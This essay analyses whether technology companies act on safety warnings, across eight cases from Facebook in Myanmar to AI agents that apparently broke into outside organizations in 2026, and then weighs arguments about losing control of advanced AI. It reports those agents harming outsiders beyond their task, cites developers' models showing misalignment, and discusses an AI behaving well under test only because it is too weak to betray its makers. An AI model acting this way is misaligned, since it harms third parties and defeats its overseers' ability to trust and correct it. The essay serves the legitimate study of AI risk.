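The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's original policy and those modeled on it helped shape all three laws. Voluntary commitments can be useful even when companies later weaken them, because lawmakers may already have copied the stronger parts.

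The US government has also acted without a new law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on July 1. An executive order in June had described early government access to models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing. The government showed that it can take a model off the market almost as quickly as California stopped Cruise's cars. But it has published no standard for using this power, so companies cannot easily plan their precautions around it.

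### The four questions

The warnings to AI developers came largely from inside the companies. From 2023 onward, the developers described the dangers of misuse, theft and loss of control in their policies, and Leike and other employees objected when they thought OpenAI was neglecting its plans.

Some precautions required much greater sacrifices than others. Publishing a report on time takes little money or effort. A fifth of OpenAI's computing power was worth a great deal of money, and a long pause could have lost Anthropic its position among the leading developers. Both companies knew this when they made their promises, though Anthropic underestimated how hard the strictest security would be to achieve.

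OpenAI probably gave its Superalignment team much less than most people thought it had promised. Anthropic introduced the safeguards it had promised for its 2025 models, then dropped its pause commitment before it had to decide whether to act on it. Google and xAI published some reports late, and Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline altogether. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays that no agreement required, and both gave outsiders access that companies rarely allow.

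The evidence of what companies promised and how they changed their policies is excellent because the texts are public. The evidence about OpenAI's computing power is weaker because it comes mostly from anonymous sources. No known disaster has resulted from a broken safety promise. Nobody can say what the Superalignment team would have discovered with more chips. But two years after OpenAI closed the team, Altman said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", the kind of problem the team had been set up to solve.

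## What the cases share, where they differ, and how they were chosen

The eight cases differ in their outcomes, in how clear the warnings were, and in what the companies did about them. Nobody has traced a disaster to a broken AI safety promise, but one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg less than six months after the company took the second operator out of the cars.

| Case | Warnings | Main precaution and its burden | What the company did | Evidence of harm, and of the company's part in it |
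|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook in Myanmar | Clear, from 2013 | Burmese-speaking reviewers; low | Took its main steps in 2018, after the expulsion | Harm certain, Facebook's contribution unclear |
| Instagram and teenagers | Clear, from its own researchers by 2019 | Default limits; some lost engagement | Relied on optional tools until 2024 | Weak for teenagers in general, better for unwanted sexual advances |
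| YouTube | Clear about bad videos, less so about radicalization | Not recommending borderline videos; low | Refused, then adopted it in 2019 | Weak |
| Uber and Waymo | Clear at Uber | A second operator; moderate | Uber removed the operator, while Waymo expanded slowly | Strong for Uber's crash |
| Microsoft | Clear in 2002, general before the 2023 theft | Reviewing Windows; high. Replacing keys; moderate | Reviewed Windows but stopped replacing keys | Strong for the theft |
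| Chatbots and children | Clear about the kinds of harm | From deleting bad rules to strict age checks; low to high | Acted mostly after a death, lawsuit or scandal | Strong for Grok's images, limited for suicides |
| AI agents | General, plus one record that nobody read | Checking that test machines were offline; very low | Added checks after July 2026 | Strong, but the known damage is small |
| Developers' promises | Clear, from the developers themselves | From prompt reports to long pauses; low to very high | Kept the cheaper promises more reliably | No known disaster |

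Every case includes a warning of some kind, and most include a precaution that would have cost little. Expense therefore explains less than one might expect about whether companies took precautions. Uber rarely watched recordings it already had, while Microsoft spent more than $100 million reviewing Windows.

The strength of the evidence depends more on the records than on the scale of the harm. The expulsion of the Rohingya was by far the greatest harm, but the evidence of Facebook's part in it is much weaker than the evidence of Uber's part in one death.

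Critics and researchers have proposed five main causes for these failures. Each fits some of the cases and not others.

### Harm to outsiders

A company has little commercial reason to prevent harm to people who neither make nor buy its product. Herzberg was not an Uber passenger, the women in Grok's pictures had not asked it for anything, and the organizations that AI agents broke into had not agreed to a test.

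But the teenagers on Instagram and the lonely children on Character.AI were users, and Microsoft's paying customers knew nothing about the old signing key that hackers used to steal their email in 2023. Whether people can recognize a danger in time to complain or leave seems to matter at least as much as whether they are customers.

### Growth targets and safety staff

At both YouTube and Meta, people inside the company saw a problem but could not get anyone to act on it. YouTube turned down Yonatan Zunger's proposal while pursuing a billion hours of viewing a day. Meta kept relying on optional safety tools after employees had called that strategy ineffective.

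Interviews suggest that this is common. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly to ethics staff but put launch dates first, and the ethics staff had no power to delay a launch. One intern's team, at a company that depended on engagement, could justify slowing the product down only by showing that the company would otherwise lose more money, and he never saw evidence that strong. Reorganizations also gave him three bosses in three months. Such changes broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on in place of authority.

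Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 professionals who had similar difficulties (*Minimum Viable Ethics*, 2024). These professionals succeeded mainly when they could present a change as a response to regulation or as an improvement in product quality. Bill Gates made the quality argument for security in his 2002 memo, but a girl's unhappiness with her body is harder to present as a defect in Instagram. Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 red teamers, people who attack an AI system to find its flaws, and found that resistance and inertia in their organizations made the red teamers' work less effective (*Organization Matters*, 2025).

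An obvious weakness of these studies is that safety staff may overestimate how often they are right. Ali and colleagues also contacted more than 150 people, so those who agreed to talk may not be typical. But they interviewed a few outsiders. One was a director at a large company whose algorithms academics had repeatedly criticized for racial bias. He said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was "well-managed."

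The most recent overview, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It covers 161 studies of people who do this work. Few of them knew the software tools for detecting bias before 2022, but many have used them routinely since 2023, and some companies have replaced voluntary principles with compulsory checks. Yet more than 120 of the studies found that staff lacked the necessary expertise or training. Most of its authors work at Microsoft. The studies describe what employees do and don't establish that products became safer.

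This cause fits the Uber and AI agent cases poorly. Uber's self-driving unit had no full-time safety manager to overrule, and Anthropic is not known to have refused a request to check Irregular's machines.

### Warnings that did not reach the right people

The sociologist Diane Vaughan has shown how an organization can take a serious risk without anyone deciding to be reckless. Her best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers found that the gas had eroded some of the seals, but the shuttles kept returning safely, so people at NASA and its contractor gradually came to accept the erosion.

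Before Challenger's launch on January 28, 1986, engineers at the contractor advised against flying below 53°F (Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). NASA launched in colder weather, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, add that the burden of proof had reversed. NASA had once needed evidence that a flight was safe, but by 1986 engineers needed evidence that it was unsafe. According to *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book by the US health agency AHRQ, she also found that knowledge was scattered among groups that did not share it, and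 that people explained away unwelcome test results.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Vaughan wrote in *NASA Revisited* that the agency had again "repeatedly defined the problem as an acceptable risk". NASA had no shareholders and sold no advertising, so this kind of failure can happen without either.

Several of the technology cases resemble Challenger. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before one of them killed Herzberg. Facebook sent Aela Callan to officials who could not deal with the problem she described. For months, nobody read Anthropic's record of the January break-in.

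Instagram is different, because Arturo Béjar emailed his survey results directly to Mark Zuckerberg. Other employees had trouble producing such results, and lawyers at Meta and YouTube reportedly kept some of them from looking for problems. The engineers and managers Vaughan studied sincerely believed the launch was safe, whereas these companies seem to have avoided finding out whether their products were.

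Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, call this second pattern "no bad news." Their main example is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk model showed that rising interest rates would hurt it. The bank changed the model's assumptions and collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. They also apply the label to Meta, citing Frances Haugen's testimony that the company systematically ignored its research on Instagram. That goes too far, since Meta did test hiding like counts.

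The difference affects the remedy. A better reporting system may save lives if a warning gets lost, but an outside inspector or a court is more likely to help if managers would rather not receive it.

### Rivals and deadlines

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin's theory of a race explains the Microsoft, OpenAI and Uber cases best. Microsoft rushed to release Bing Chat to challenge Google, and OpenAI declared its "Code Orange" because of competition. Uber was far behind Waymo when it removed the second operator.

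Facebook had no serious rival in Myanmar, however, and competition had little to do with Microsoft's old signing key. Waymo had plenty of competitors and was still more careful than Uber. Competition can even encourage precautions, as when OpenAI let in outside assessors a month after Anthropic did.

People can also rush without a competitor. Kroll and colleagues point to Chernobyl, where the Soviet leadership demanded faster construction of nuclear plants. By the night of the accident in 1986, operators had delayed a safety test for hours so that the plant could keep supplying power to factories that had end-of-quarter quotas to meet. Deadlines seem to be the more general cause, and competition is one of several reasons for setting them.

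### Late and small penalties

Meta has paid the Rohingya nothing. Its settlement over teenagers came 14 years after it bought Instagram, and the guaranteed part is about 0.6 percent of Meta's annual revenue. YouTube has paid no penalty for its political recommendations.

In Uber's case, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system she only partly controls.

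But a quick penalty does not guarantee good behavior. Cruise misled regulators even though it knew that California could suspend its permits. A penalty is also not always necessary, since Microsoft reviewed Windows in 2002 because its customers were angry. Penalties may also come late because the evidence is weak, and then a court is right to be slow.

None of the five causes fits all eight cases. Deadlines and weak authority for safety staff explain the most, and slow penalties help explain why the social networks changed so late. Eight cases are too few to show how much each cause matters, because five causes that may each be present or absent can occur in 32 combinations. People also proposed some of these causes after studying the same failures, so we should expect those causes to fit.

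### Why failures are easier to remember

Most of the cases became well known because something went wrong, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how often companies neglect precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies receive 100 well-founded warnings and act on 80. Of the 20 they ignore, 10 lead to serious harm and become well known. Of the 80 they act on, only two do. Anyone who collects the well-known cases will find neglect in 10 of 12, or 83 percent, although the companies ignored only 20 percent of the warnings.

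Research on disasters has the same problem. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases establish how organizations drift toward danger, "not how often they end in failure." They also note that the full record exists only after the failure.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a warning. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told how the war ended thought that ending had been more likely than the others did. In the same way, the testers who felt that OpenAI's flattering update was slightly odd look more farsighted now than they could have at the time.

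### Three quiet successes

The best-known prevented disaster is the Year 2000 problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 2000, such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 00 − 65, or −65. Programmers rewrote the dates with four digits or added a rule, such as reading 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. The repair was simple, but programmers had to find every date in millions of programs and test the results. The US Commerce Department estimated that the work would cost Americans about $100 billion.

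Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Countries such as Italy had prepared much less and also had few problems, so some of the money spent on preparation was probably wasted. But those countries used software that others had repaired. Not all of the failures were trivial, either. A British laboratory program miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down syndrome.

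The repairs are good evidence for Steven Pinker's view of engineers, but the companies had much better reasons to act than Facebook had in Myanmar. They knew the exact date of the danger, and most of the damage would have been to their own business.

Shared databases of child abuse images are closer to the other cases, because the victims are outsiders. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which reduces a picture to a string of numbers called a hash. The program makes a small grayscale copy of the picture, divides it into a grid and measures how the brightness changes in each part. Resizing or slightly altering the picture barely changes the hash. A company can therefore compare the hash of each upload with hashes of known abuse images without keeping the images themselves.

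Microsoft donated the technology to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and Facebook adopted it in 2011. US law requires companies to report such images when they find them but does not make them search, so searching was largely a voluntary precaution. The center received about 36 million reports in 2023.

That number measures detection, not how many children the system protected, and many reports are of copies of the same picture. Hashes also cannot identify new images, and scanning private files intrudes on privacy. Still, Facebook took this precaution when it had hardly any Burmese-speaking reviewers. The images are illegal almost everywhere and nobody defends them, so the company did not have to weigh the harm against free speech or lost engagement.

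Companies were slower to apply the method to terrorism. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025), who used to work on safety at TikTok, recalls that the companies had no formal way to share information on terrorist content until they set up a joint forum, after years of Islamic State propaganda.

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details only after the maker has had time to fix it. In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could have used it to send people who typed their bank's address to a fake site. Many companies' products shared the flaw, so if one company had fixed its product first, it would have alerted attackers to the flaw in the others. Engineers from several companies met secretly at Microsoft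 in March and released their fixes together on July 8.

The details leaked about two weeks later, before everyone had installed the repair, but many systems were already safe. One drawback of the practice is that customers do not know about a flaw while its maker is working on it. The practice became common partly because researchers could threaten to publish, which gave companies a deadline to fix flaws rather than to launch products.

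### Warnings that turned out to be wrong

A list of disasters also leaves out false alarms, so it makes warnings look more reliable than they are. If most warnings are wrong, a company that ignores one may be acting sensibly.

The best-known attempt to count false alarms is by Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They collected 88 cases in which somebody had accused governments of regulating a health or environmental risk that did not exist, then checked each accusation against scientific reviews.

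| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The science was still unsettled | 32 |
| Nobody had regulated the alleged risk | 11 |
| Critics had ignored other risks of the same thing | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four were swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. The result is striking because most of the accusations came from critics of regulation, who had good reason to choose convincing examples.

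The figure of four in 88 still makes false alarms look too rare, because it counts the 32 unsettled cases as if none were false alarms. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real risks or false alarms, four were false, or one in eight. They also excluded 11 alarms that governments never acted on, including the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That claim did harm without any regulation, because some parents refused the vaccine. If all 11 were false, the share would rise to 15 of 43, or about 35 percent. That is probably too high, since one of them concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

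A mistaken precaution can also hurt people. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine. Roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew, but the committee never properly discussed one adviser's suggestion to store the vaccine until the danger was clearer.

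None of the 88 cases concerned social media or AI. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) gives a much less flattering history of fears about media. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency and helped get them legally restricted, but delinquency did not go away. Similar fears followed about television, video games and smartphones.

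Orben describes a cycle of four stages. The public becomes worried about a new technology, and politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they reach firm conclusions, a newer technology arrives and the public starts worrying about that instead.

Orben's history is a good reason to be skeptical of claims that Instagram has damaged a generation. But people can stop worrying because they have gotten used to a harm, so the end of the worry doesn't prove that the technology was safe. Orben does not recommend simply waiting for proof, either. By the time the evidence is good, a technology may be so much a part of daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

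Hansen and Tickner found few false alarms while Orben describes many, largely because they studied different kinds of alarms. Hansen and Tickner mostly studied alarms that a government agency had first found convincing, whereas Orben includes fears that spread through newspapers and parenting magazines. Many of the warnings in the eight cases were more specific than either kind. For example, Zunger identified a type of video and a way to limit it, and Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones. The broader claims about mass radicalization and teenage depression are much more like the panics Orben describes.

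### Harms that nobody discovers

When people forget successes and false alarms, companies look worse than they are and their critics look wiser. Undiscovered failures have the opposite effect. Two of the organizations that Claude broke into had not noticed, and the public knows about those break-ins only because Anthropic searched its records.

Outside researchers have also lost some of their means of finding such failures, as Belli (2026) describes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. Luca Belli co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team in 2017, when social networks were beginning to share data with researchers. No American law required the networks to keep doing so. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023 and began charging up to tens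 of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

Companies have some legitimate reasons to restrict access, since researchers can mishandle personal data. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data for studying serious risks to society. Belli, who worked on those rules, thinks chatbots will be even harder to study from outside, because only the user and the company can see a conversation.

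When outsiders cannot collect data, they depend more on leaks and lawsuits. Whistleblowers and lawyers select the most damaging documents, so restricting data can hide a company's ordinary failures and also make it seem to act in worse faith than it does. Meta might have a better reputation if more people could check its claims.

### What a fair sample would need

These distortions work in different directions, so assuming that companies are better or worse than they look would not correct for them. A fair sample would have to start from warnings rather than disasters. Researchers could draw a random sample from all the safety concerns that employees and outsiders raised at several companies during a given period. They would record how specific each warning was, what precaution it called for and what the company did. They would look up what happened afterward only when these records were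 complete, so that hindsight could not influence their judgment.

Such a study would need internal records from careful companies as well as those being sued. Surveys are a poor substitute. In one cited by Ali and colleagues, 80 percent of people who audit algorithms said that clients had failed to carry out their recommendations, which could mean a client ignored one recommendation or a hundred. Barkett and colleagues suggest copying the system that lets American pilots report safety problems anonymously and without fear of punishment. Such a system would collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, though some employees would still report more readily than others.

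The scoring of the 2023 White House commitments comes closest to a fair sample so far. Its 16 companies were included because they had signed, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The sample is still limited because the companies had volunteered and the researchers saw only public documents.

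## How far the record applies to advanced AI

Even a fair sample of past warnings would mostly be about products that could not escape human control. Before applying that sample to more powerful systems, we need to know how much we can conclude about an industry from a few cases, and which part of the danger depends on how careful the industry is.

### How much eight cases can prove

Suppose an industry is either careful or careless. A company faces a test whenever it has a clear warning and a precaution it can afford, and it fails if it goes ahead without the precaution. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that companies fail 30 percent of their tests in careful industries and 70 percent in careless ones. Someone who knows nothing else about an industry would start with odds of 1 to 1 that it is careless.

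A failure is 7/3 times as likely in a careless industry as in a careful one, so each failure multiplies the odds of "careless" by 7/3. Each success multiplies them by 3/7. With six failures and two successes in eight independent cases:

odds of "careless" = (7/3)⁶ × (3/7)² = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

That is a 97 percent chance that the industry is careless, which is far too confident for this record. Meta is involved in five of the eight real cases and OpenAI in four. If one chief executive's attitude explains several failures, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. Suppose the overlap leaves the equivalent of three independent cases, two failures and one success. The odds that the industry is careless are then only 7 to 3, or a 70 percent chance.

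The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone with Steven Pinker's confidence in engineers might start at 9 to 1 in favor of "careful". Eight independent cases would move that person to about 3 to 1 for "careless", but three cases would leave the odds at nearly 4 to 1 for "careful". People who agree on the history can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the industry is careful.

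Selection effects can weaken the evidence more than overlap can. If only failures could enter the list, every case on it would be a failure whether the industry was careful or careless, so the mix of outcomes would leave the odds at 1 to 1. The length of the list would be useful only if we also knew how many tests the companies had faced.

The calculation simplifies the record, where several cases combine neglect with care. But it shows why adding a ninth scandal about Meta would strengthen the argument much less than adding a company chosen without regard to its failures.

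### Three things that would have to go wrong

A careless industry doesn't cause a catastrophe unless its products are dangerous enough. For developers' neglect to end in catastrophe, three things have to be true:

1. Advanced AI would cause a catastrophe unless developers took special precautions.
2. Developers do not take those precautions.
3. Recovery fails, because nobody contains the damage in time.

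The risk is the product of the three probabilities, as long as each is estimated assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Assumption | Precautions needed | Not taken | Recovery fails | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless developers | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Careful developers | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Careless developers, better recovery | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 3.5% |
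| Careless developers, danger very doubtful | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| Careless developers, danger almost certain | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 31.5% |

The record bears mainly on the second factor, and changing that factor from 0.7 to 0.3 cuts the risk by more than half. But the last two rows differ from each other far more than the first two do. People who disagree about AI catastrophe mostly disagree about the first factor, and Facebook's conduct in Myanmar isn't evidence about whether a future AI system would be hard to control. The break-ins of 2026 do bear on the first factor, because the agents harmed outsiders whom nobody had told them to attack.

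The two calculations can be combined. Someone who still thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless should put its chance of failing the next test at 50 percent, which makes the risk 5 percent. If the odds are 7 to 3 that the company is careless, the chance of failure is 58 percent and the risk is 5.8 percent. At 30 to 1, they are about 69 and 6.9 percent. Even an overwhelming record would therefore raise the estimated risk by only about two percentage points.

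The split also leaves out one way a disaster could happen. Developers might take every precaution they know of, and the precautions might still fail, as with the Pentium chip that Stuart Russell mentioned.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who estimated risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their estimates. If companies and governments added no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With practical precautions, only five risks stayed above 10 percent, though all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

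Those figures are experts' beliefs from late 2025, before the break-ins, rather than measured frequencies. The survey also set a fairly low threshold for "catastrophe", which included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, roughly what the US government expected Americans to spend on Year 2000 repairs. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent. Still, the survey suggests that many specialists think precautions matter a great deal but would not be enough.

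### Chatbots compared with social networks

The more AI developers resemble the companies in the record, the better it predicts the second factor. The most systematic comparison is *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024), by the Stanford researcher Ruth Appel. She lists 21 features of chatbots and social networks, 12 of which the two share. For example, both record what users do and learn their preferences, and both rely on algorithms whose decisions even experts often can't explain. Both industries also attracted large amounts of money well before they were regulated.

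The other nine features differ. For example, a chatbot converses with its user rather than connecting users with one another, usually stops after answering rather than providing an endless feed, and can serve many more purposes, from writing letters to writing software. Outside the list, Appel notes that the best-known AI companies had so far relied more on subscriptions than on advertising, and that some people think AI could be far more destructive. She concludes that, for regulation, most of the differences are of degree rather than kind.

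That conclusion is reasonable for her subject, how companies and governments should handle harmful content, but it is less helpful for predicting catastrophes. The list gives equal weight to whether users can send and receive messages at once and whether a product is general-purpose. It also omits the ability to act independently, which matters most for AI agents.

One difference makes neglect by AI companies harder to excuse. They can train a model to refuse a dangerous request, so the user never sees a harmful answer, whereas social networks mostly remove posts after people have seen them. Facebook needed people who could read millions of Burmese posts, but a chatbot's developer controls the system that writes every answer, even though the developer can't foresee every conversation.

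### Leaders who admit the danger

The leaders of AI companies talk openly about losing control of their products, whereas social networks did not begin by warning the public about theirs. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

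In *Why AI Companies Are Morally More Guilty Than Social Media*, the law professor Gaia Bernstein sees AI developers' knowledge of the dangers as a reason to doubt that they will regulate themselves. A careless person doesn't pay enough attention and may change course when shown the harm, while a reckless person already knows about the danger and goes ahead. In her view, Facebook started out careless and became reckless as it learned what its products did. She considers AI developers reckless from the start because they had long discussed dangers such as emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots.

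Bernstein is persuasive about blame, since ignoring a danger one has described is worse than missing it. Her prediction is weaker, because people who know about a danger can also proceed while taking some precautions, or wait. Google, for example, held back the chatbot whose creators went on to found Character.AI. Bernstein also treats Adam Raine's death as proof that companies did nothing meaningful after Megan Garcia's lawsuit. But Garcia had sued a different company, which eventually closed open-ended chats to minors.

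Still, Instagram shows that a company can know about a problem and be slow to act on it. Meta's own researchers described Instagram's problems years before the company made strong protections automatic. An AI company's public admissions are therefore useful mainly because employees, journalists and legislators can quote them back to it.

### Does safety sell?

AI developers have a commercial motive to work on safety that Facebook lacked in Myanmar. Hate speech in Burmese did not make Facebook worse for American advertisers, but a model that ignores instructions is a worse product for almost everyone who pays for it. Customers, competing developers and safety researchers all want a model that does what people ask, within limits. *Language model safety and misuse*, OpenAI's early account of what it learned from releasing GPT-3, reports that basic safety research also made the company's systems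 considerably more useful commercially.

But customers can reward reliability only if they can recognize it. Hospitals had every reason to want an accurate tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, yet the one they used from Epic, a maker of hospital software, was faulty. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

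In *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*, Dave Karpf argues that it is common for a product to work less well than advertised and still become part of hospitals, welfare offices or armies. Trade secrets can keep outsiders from checking it. Writing in 2023, Karpf dismissed the idea that AI was close to human-level ability. That judgment looks worse now, but his point about hidden faults doesn't depend on it.

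Other faults help sell a product because customers like them. Users enjoyed ChatGPT's flattery until its effects became obvious. In other cases, the quality customers will pay for also makes a model dangerous. OpenAI's long-task model often kept trying when it met an obstacle that would have stopped earlier models. OpenAI found that this persistence helped the model solve difficult problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted.

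So the market probably makes AI developers more careful about everyday mistakes than social media companies were about hatred and bullying. It gives them much less reason to prevent a rare failure, because customers can't avoid a product over a fault they don't know about until it causes a disaster.

### When the makers are victims too

The most obvious difference between extinction and the harms in the record is that an AI that killed everyone would kill its developers and their families, whereas no one at Facebook's headquarters was in danger from Myanmar's army. Because the harm would not be purely an externality, developers have a very strong reason to be careful.

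Developers' own safety gives them less reason to guard against smaller catastrophes. A cyberattack that closed hospitals for a month could kill many people without harming the developer whose model made it possible. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them.

Self-preservation also protects people only from dangers they believe in. Thomas Midgley, for example, poisoned himself with the leaded fuel he was promoting. Some AI researchers think the catastrophe stories are nonsense, so self-preservation gives them no reason to prepare for a catastrophe.

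Competition can weaken the motive to take precautions even in people who believe in the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head of a company thinks its project has a 2 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but that if she stops, a less careful rival will take her place and the chance will be 3 percent. Going ahead then looks safer, even to someone who cares only about surviving. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its promise to pause.

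If five companies each continue developing advanced AI because they believe they are the most careful, at most one of them is right. An agreement that stopped all five would also be safer than any choice one of them could make alone.

### The case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing systems early and in steps to learn from their use. OpenAI bases its argument for this approach on how it expects AI to develop. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect a sudden moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were true, developers could only practice for that moment by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

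OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If so, developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe, and a company that keeps its models in the laboratory learns much less. Releases also give society time to adjust. If people first use AI as a clumsy writing assistant, they have some years to learn about its faults before AI can run a company.

There is decent evidence that developers learn things from use that they could not have learned from tests. People misused GPT-3 in ways that often differed from what OpenAI had feared most. Years later, employees' use of OpenAI's model for long tasks exposed failures that tests had missed. A company can also deploy iteratively without releasing everything. OpenAI says it may restrict riskier models to trusted users or secure settings, and it compares its several layers of safeguards with those in aerospace and nuclear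 power.

One weakness of this method is that a company learns mostly about what it has decided to measure, and only if somebody looks at the results. YouTube and Facebook also released their products early, measured the results and made constant adjustments. For years they measured viewing time and engagement, and those are what improved. OpenAI's flattering update came from the same sort of process. Anthropic had a record of its first break-in for months before anyone read it.

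The AI researcher John Wentworth raises a different objection in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. He argues that if this works for AI, humanity will probably survive whatever else it does. So if AI does kill us, it will most likely be in a case where this process breaks down, for instance because a problem stays hidden. A long run of corrected mistakes is therefore only weak evidence of safety, because almost by definition it includes only mistakes that developers were able to find and fix.

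### If there is no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the strongest form of this argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence. His best example is Viking 1, a probe that landed on Mars in 1976. Nobody could repair it in person, so NASA's engineers had designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its aging battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA never heard from the probe again, and the engineers could not correct the mistake because it had cut off the radio link they needed to send a fix.

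Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would be like that probe, but with everyone on board. People can study weaker systems first, but they can safely run only experiments whose failure wouldn't kill everyone. The AI in such an experiment must be too weak to overpower humanity, and it may be able to work that out. Yudkowsky compares this to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending him ten. He may repay the loan because he is honest, or because ten dollars isn't worth stealing.

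*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a more precise version of this argument. It divides AI systems into those that come before an AI could really betray its makers and those that come after. Researchers can try to imitate the later conditions in the laboratory, but to apply what they learn, they need a theory of how an AI's mind changes between the two periods, and nobody can test that theory in advance.

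The journalist Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that the change will be so abrupt. If AI improves gradually, each generation may differ only a little from the one before, and methods that worked on one may work on the next. Developers could also use trustworthy systems to help study more capable ones. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* points out that even many researchers who fear an AI takeover expect several competing systems to become more capable over years, which would give people many chances to catch them misbehaving.

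In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who accepts that there may be a first critical try but thinks people can learn a lot beforehand through experiments and trial and error. Yudkowsky replies that he never denied this. NASA had learned a great deal from earlier probes, but not enough to prevent the loss of the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit.

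So the two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will still be true of stronger ones. Gradual progress makes a large surprise less likely, but it also creates more chances for small ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI reaches superintelligence in ten steps, and that each step carries a 1 percent chance that the old methods fail irreversibly. The chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10 percent. That is much lower than the risk from a single leap with a 50 percent chance of failure, but still far higher than the risk of collapse anyone would accept in a bridge.

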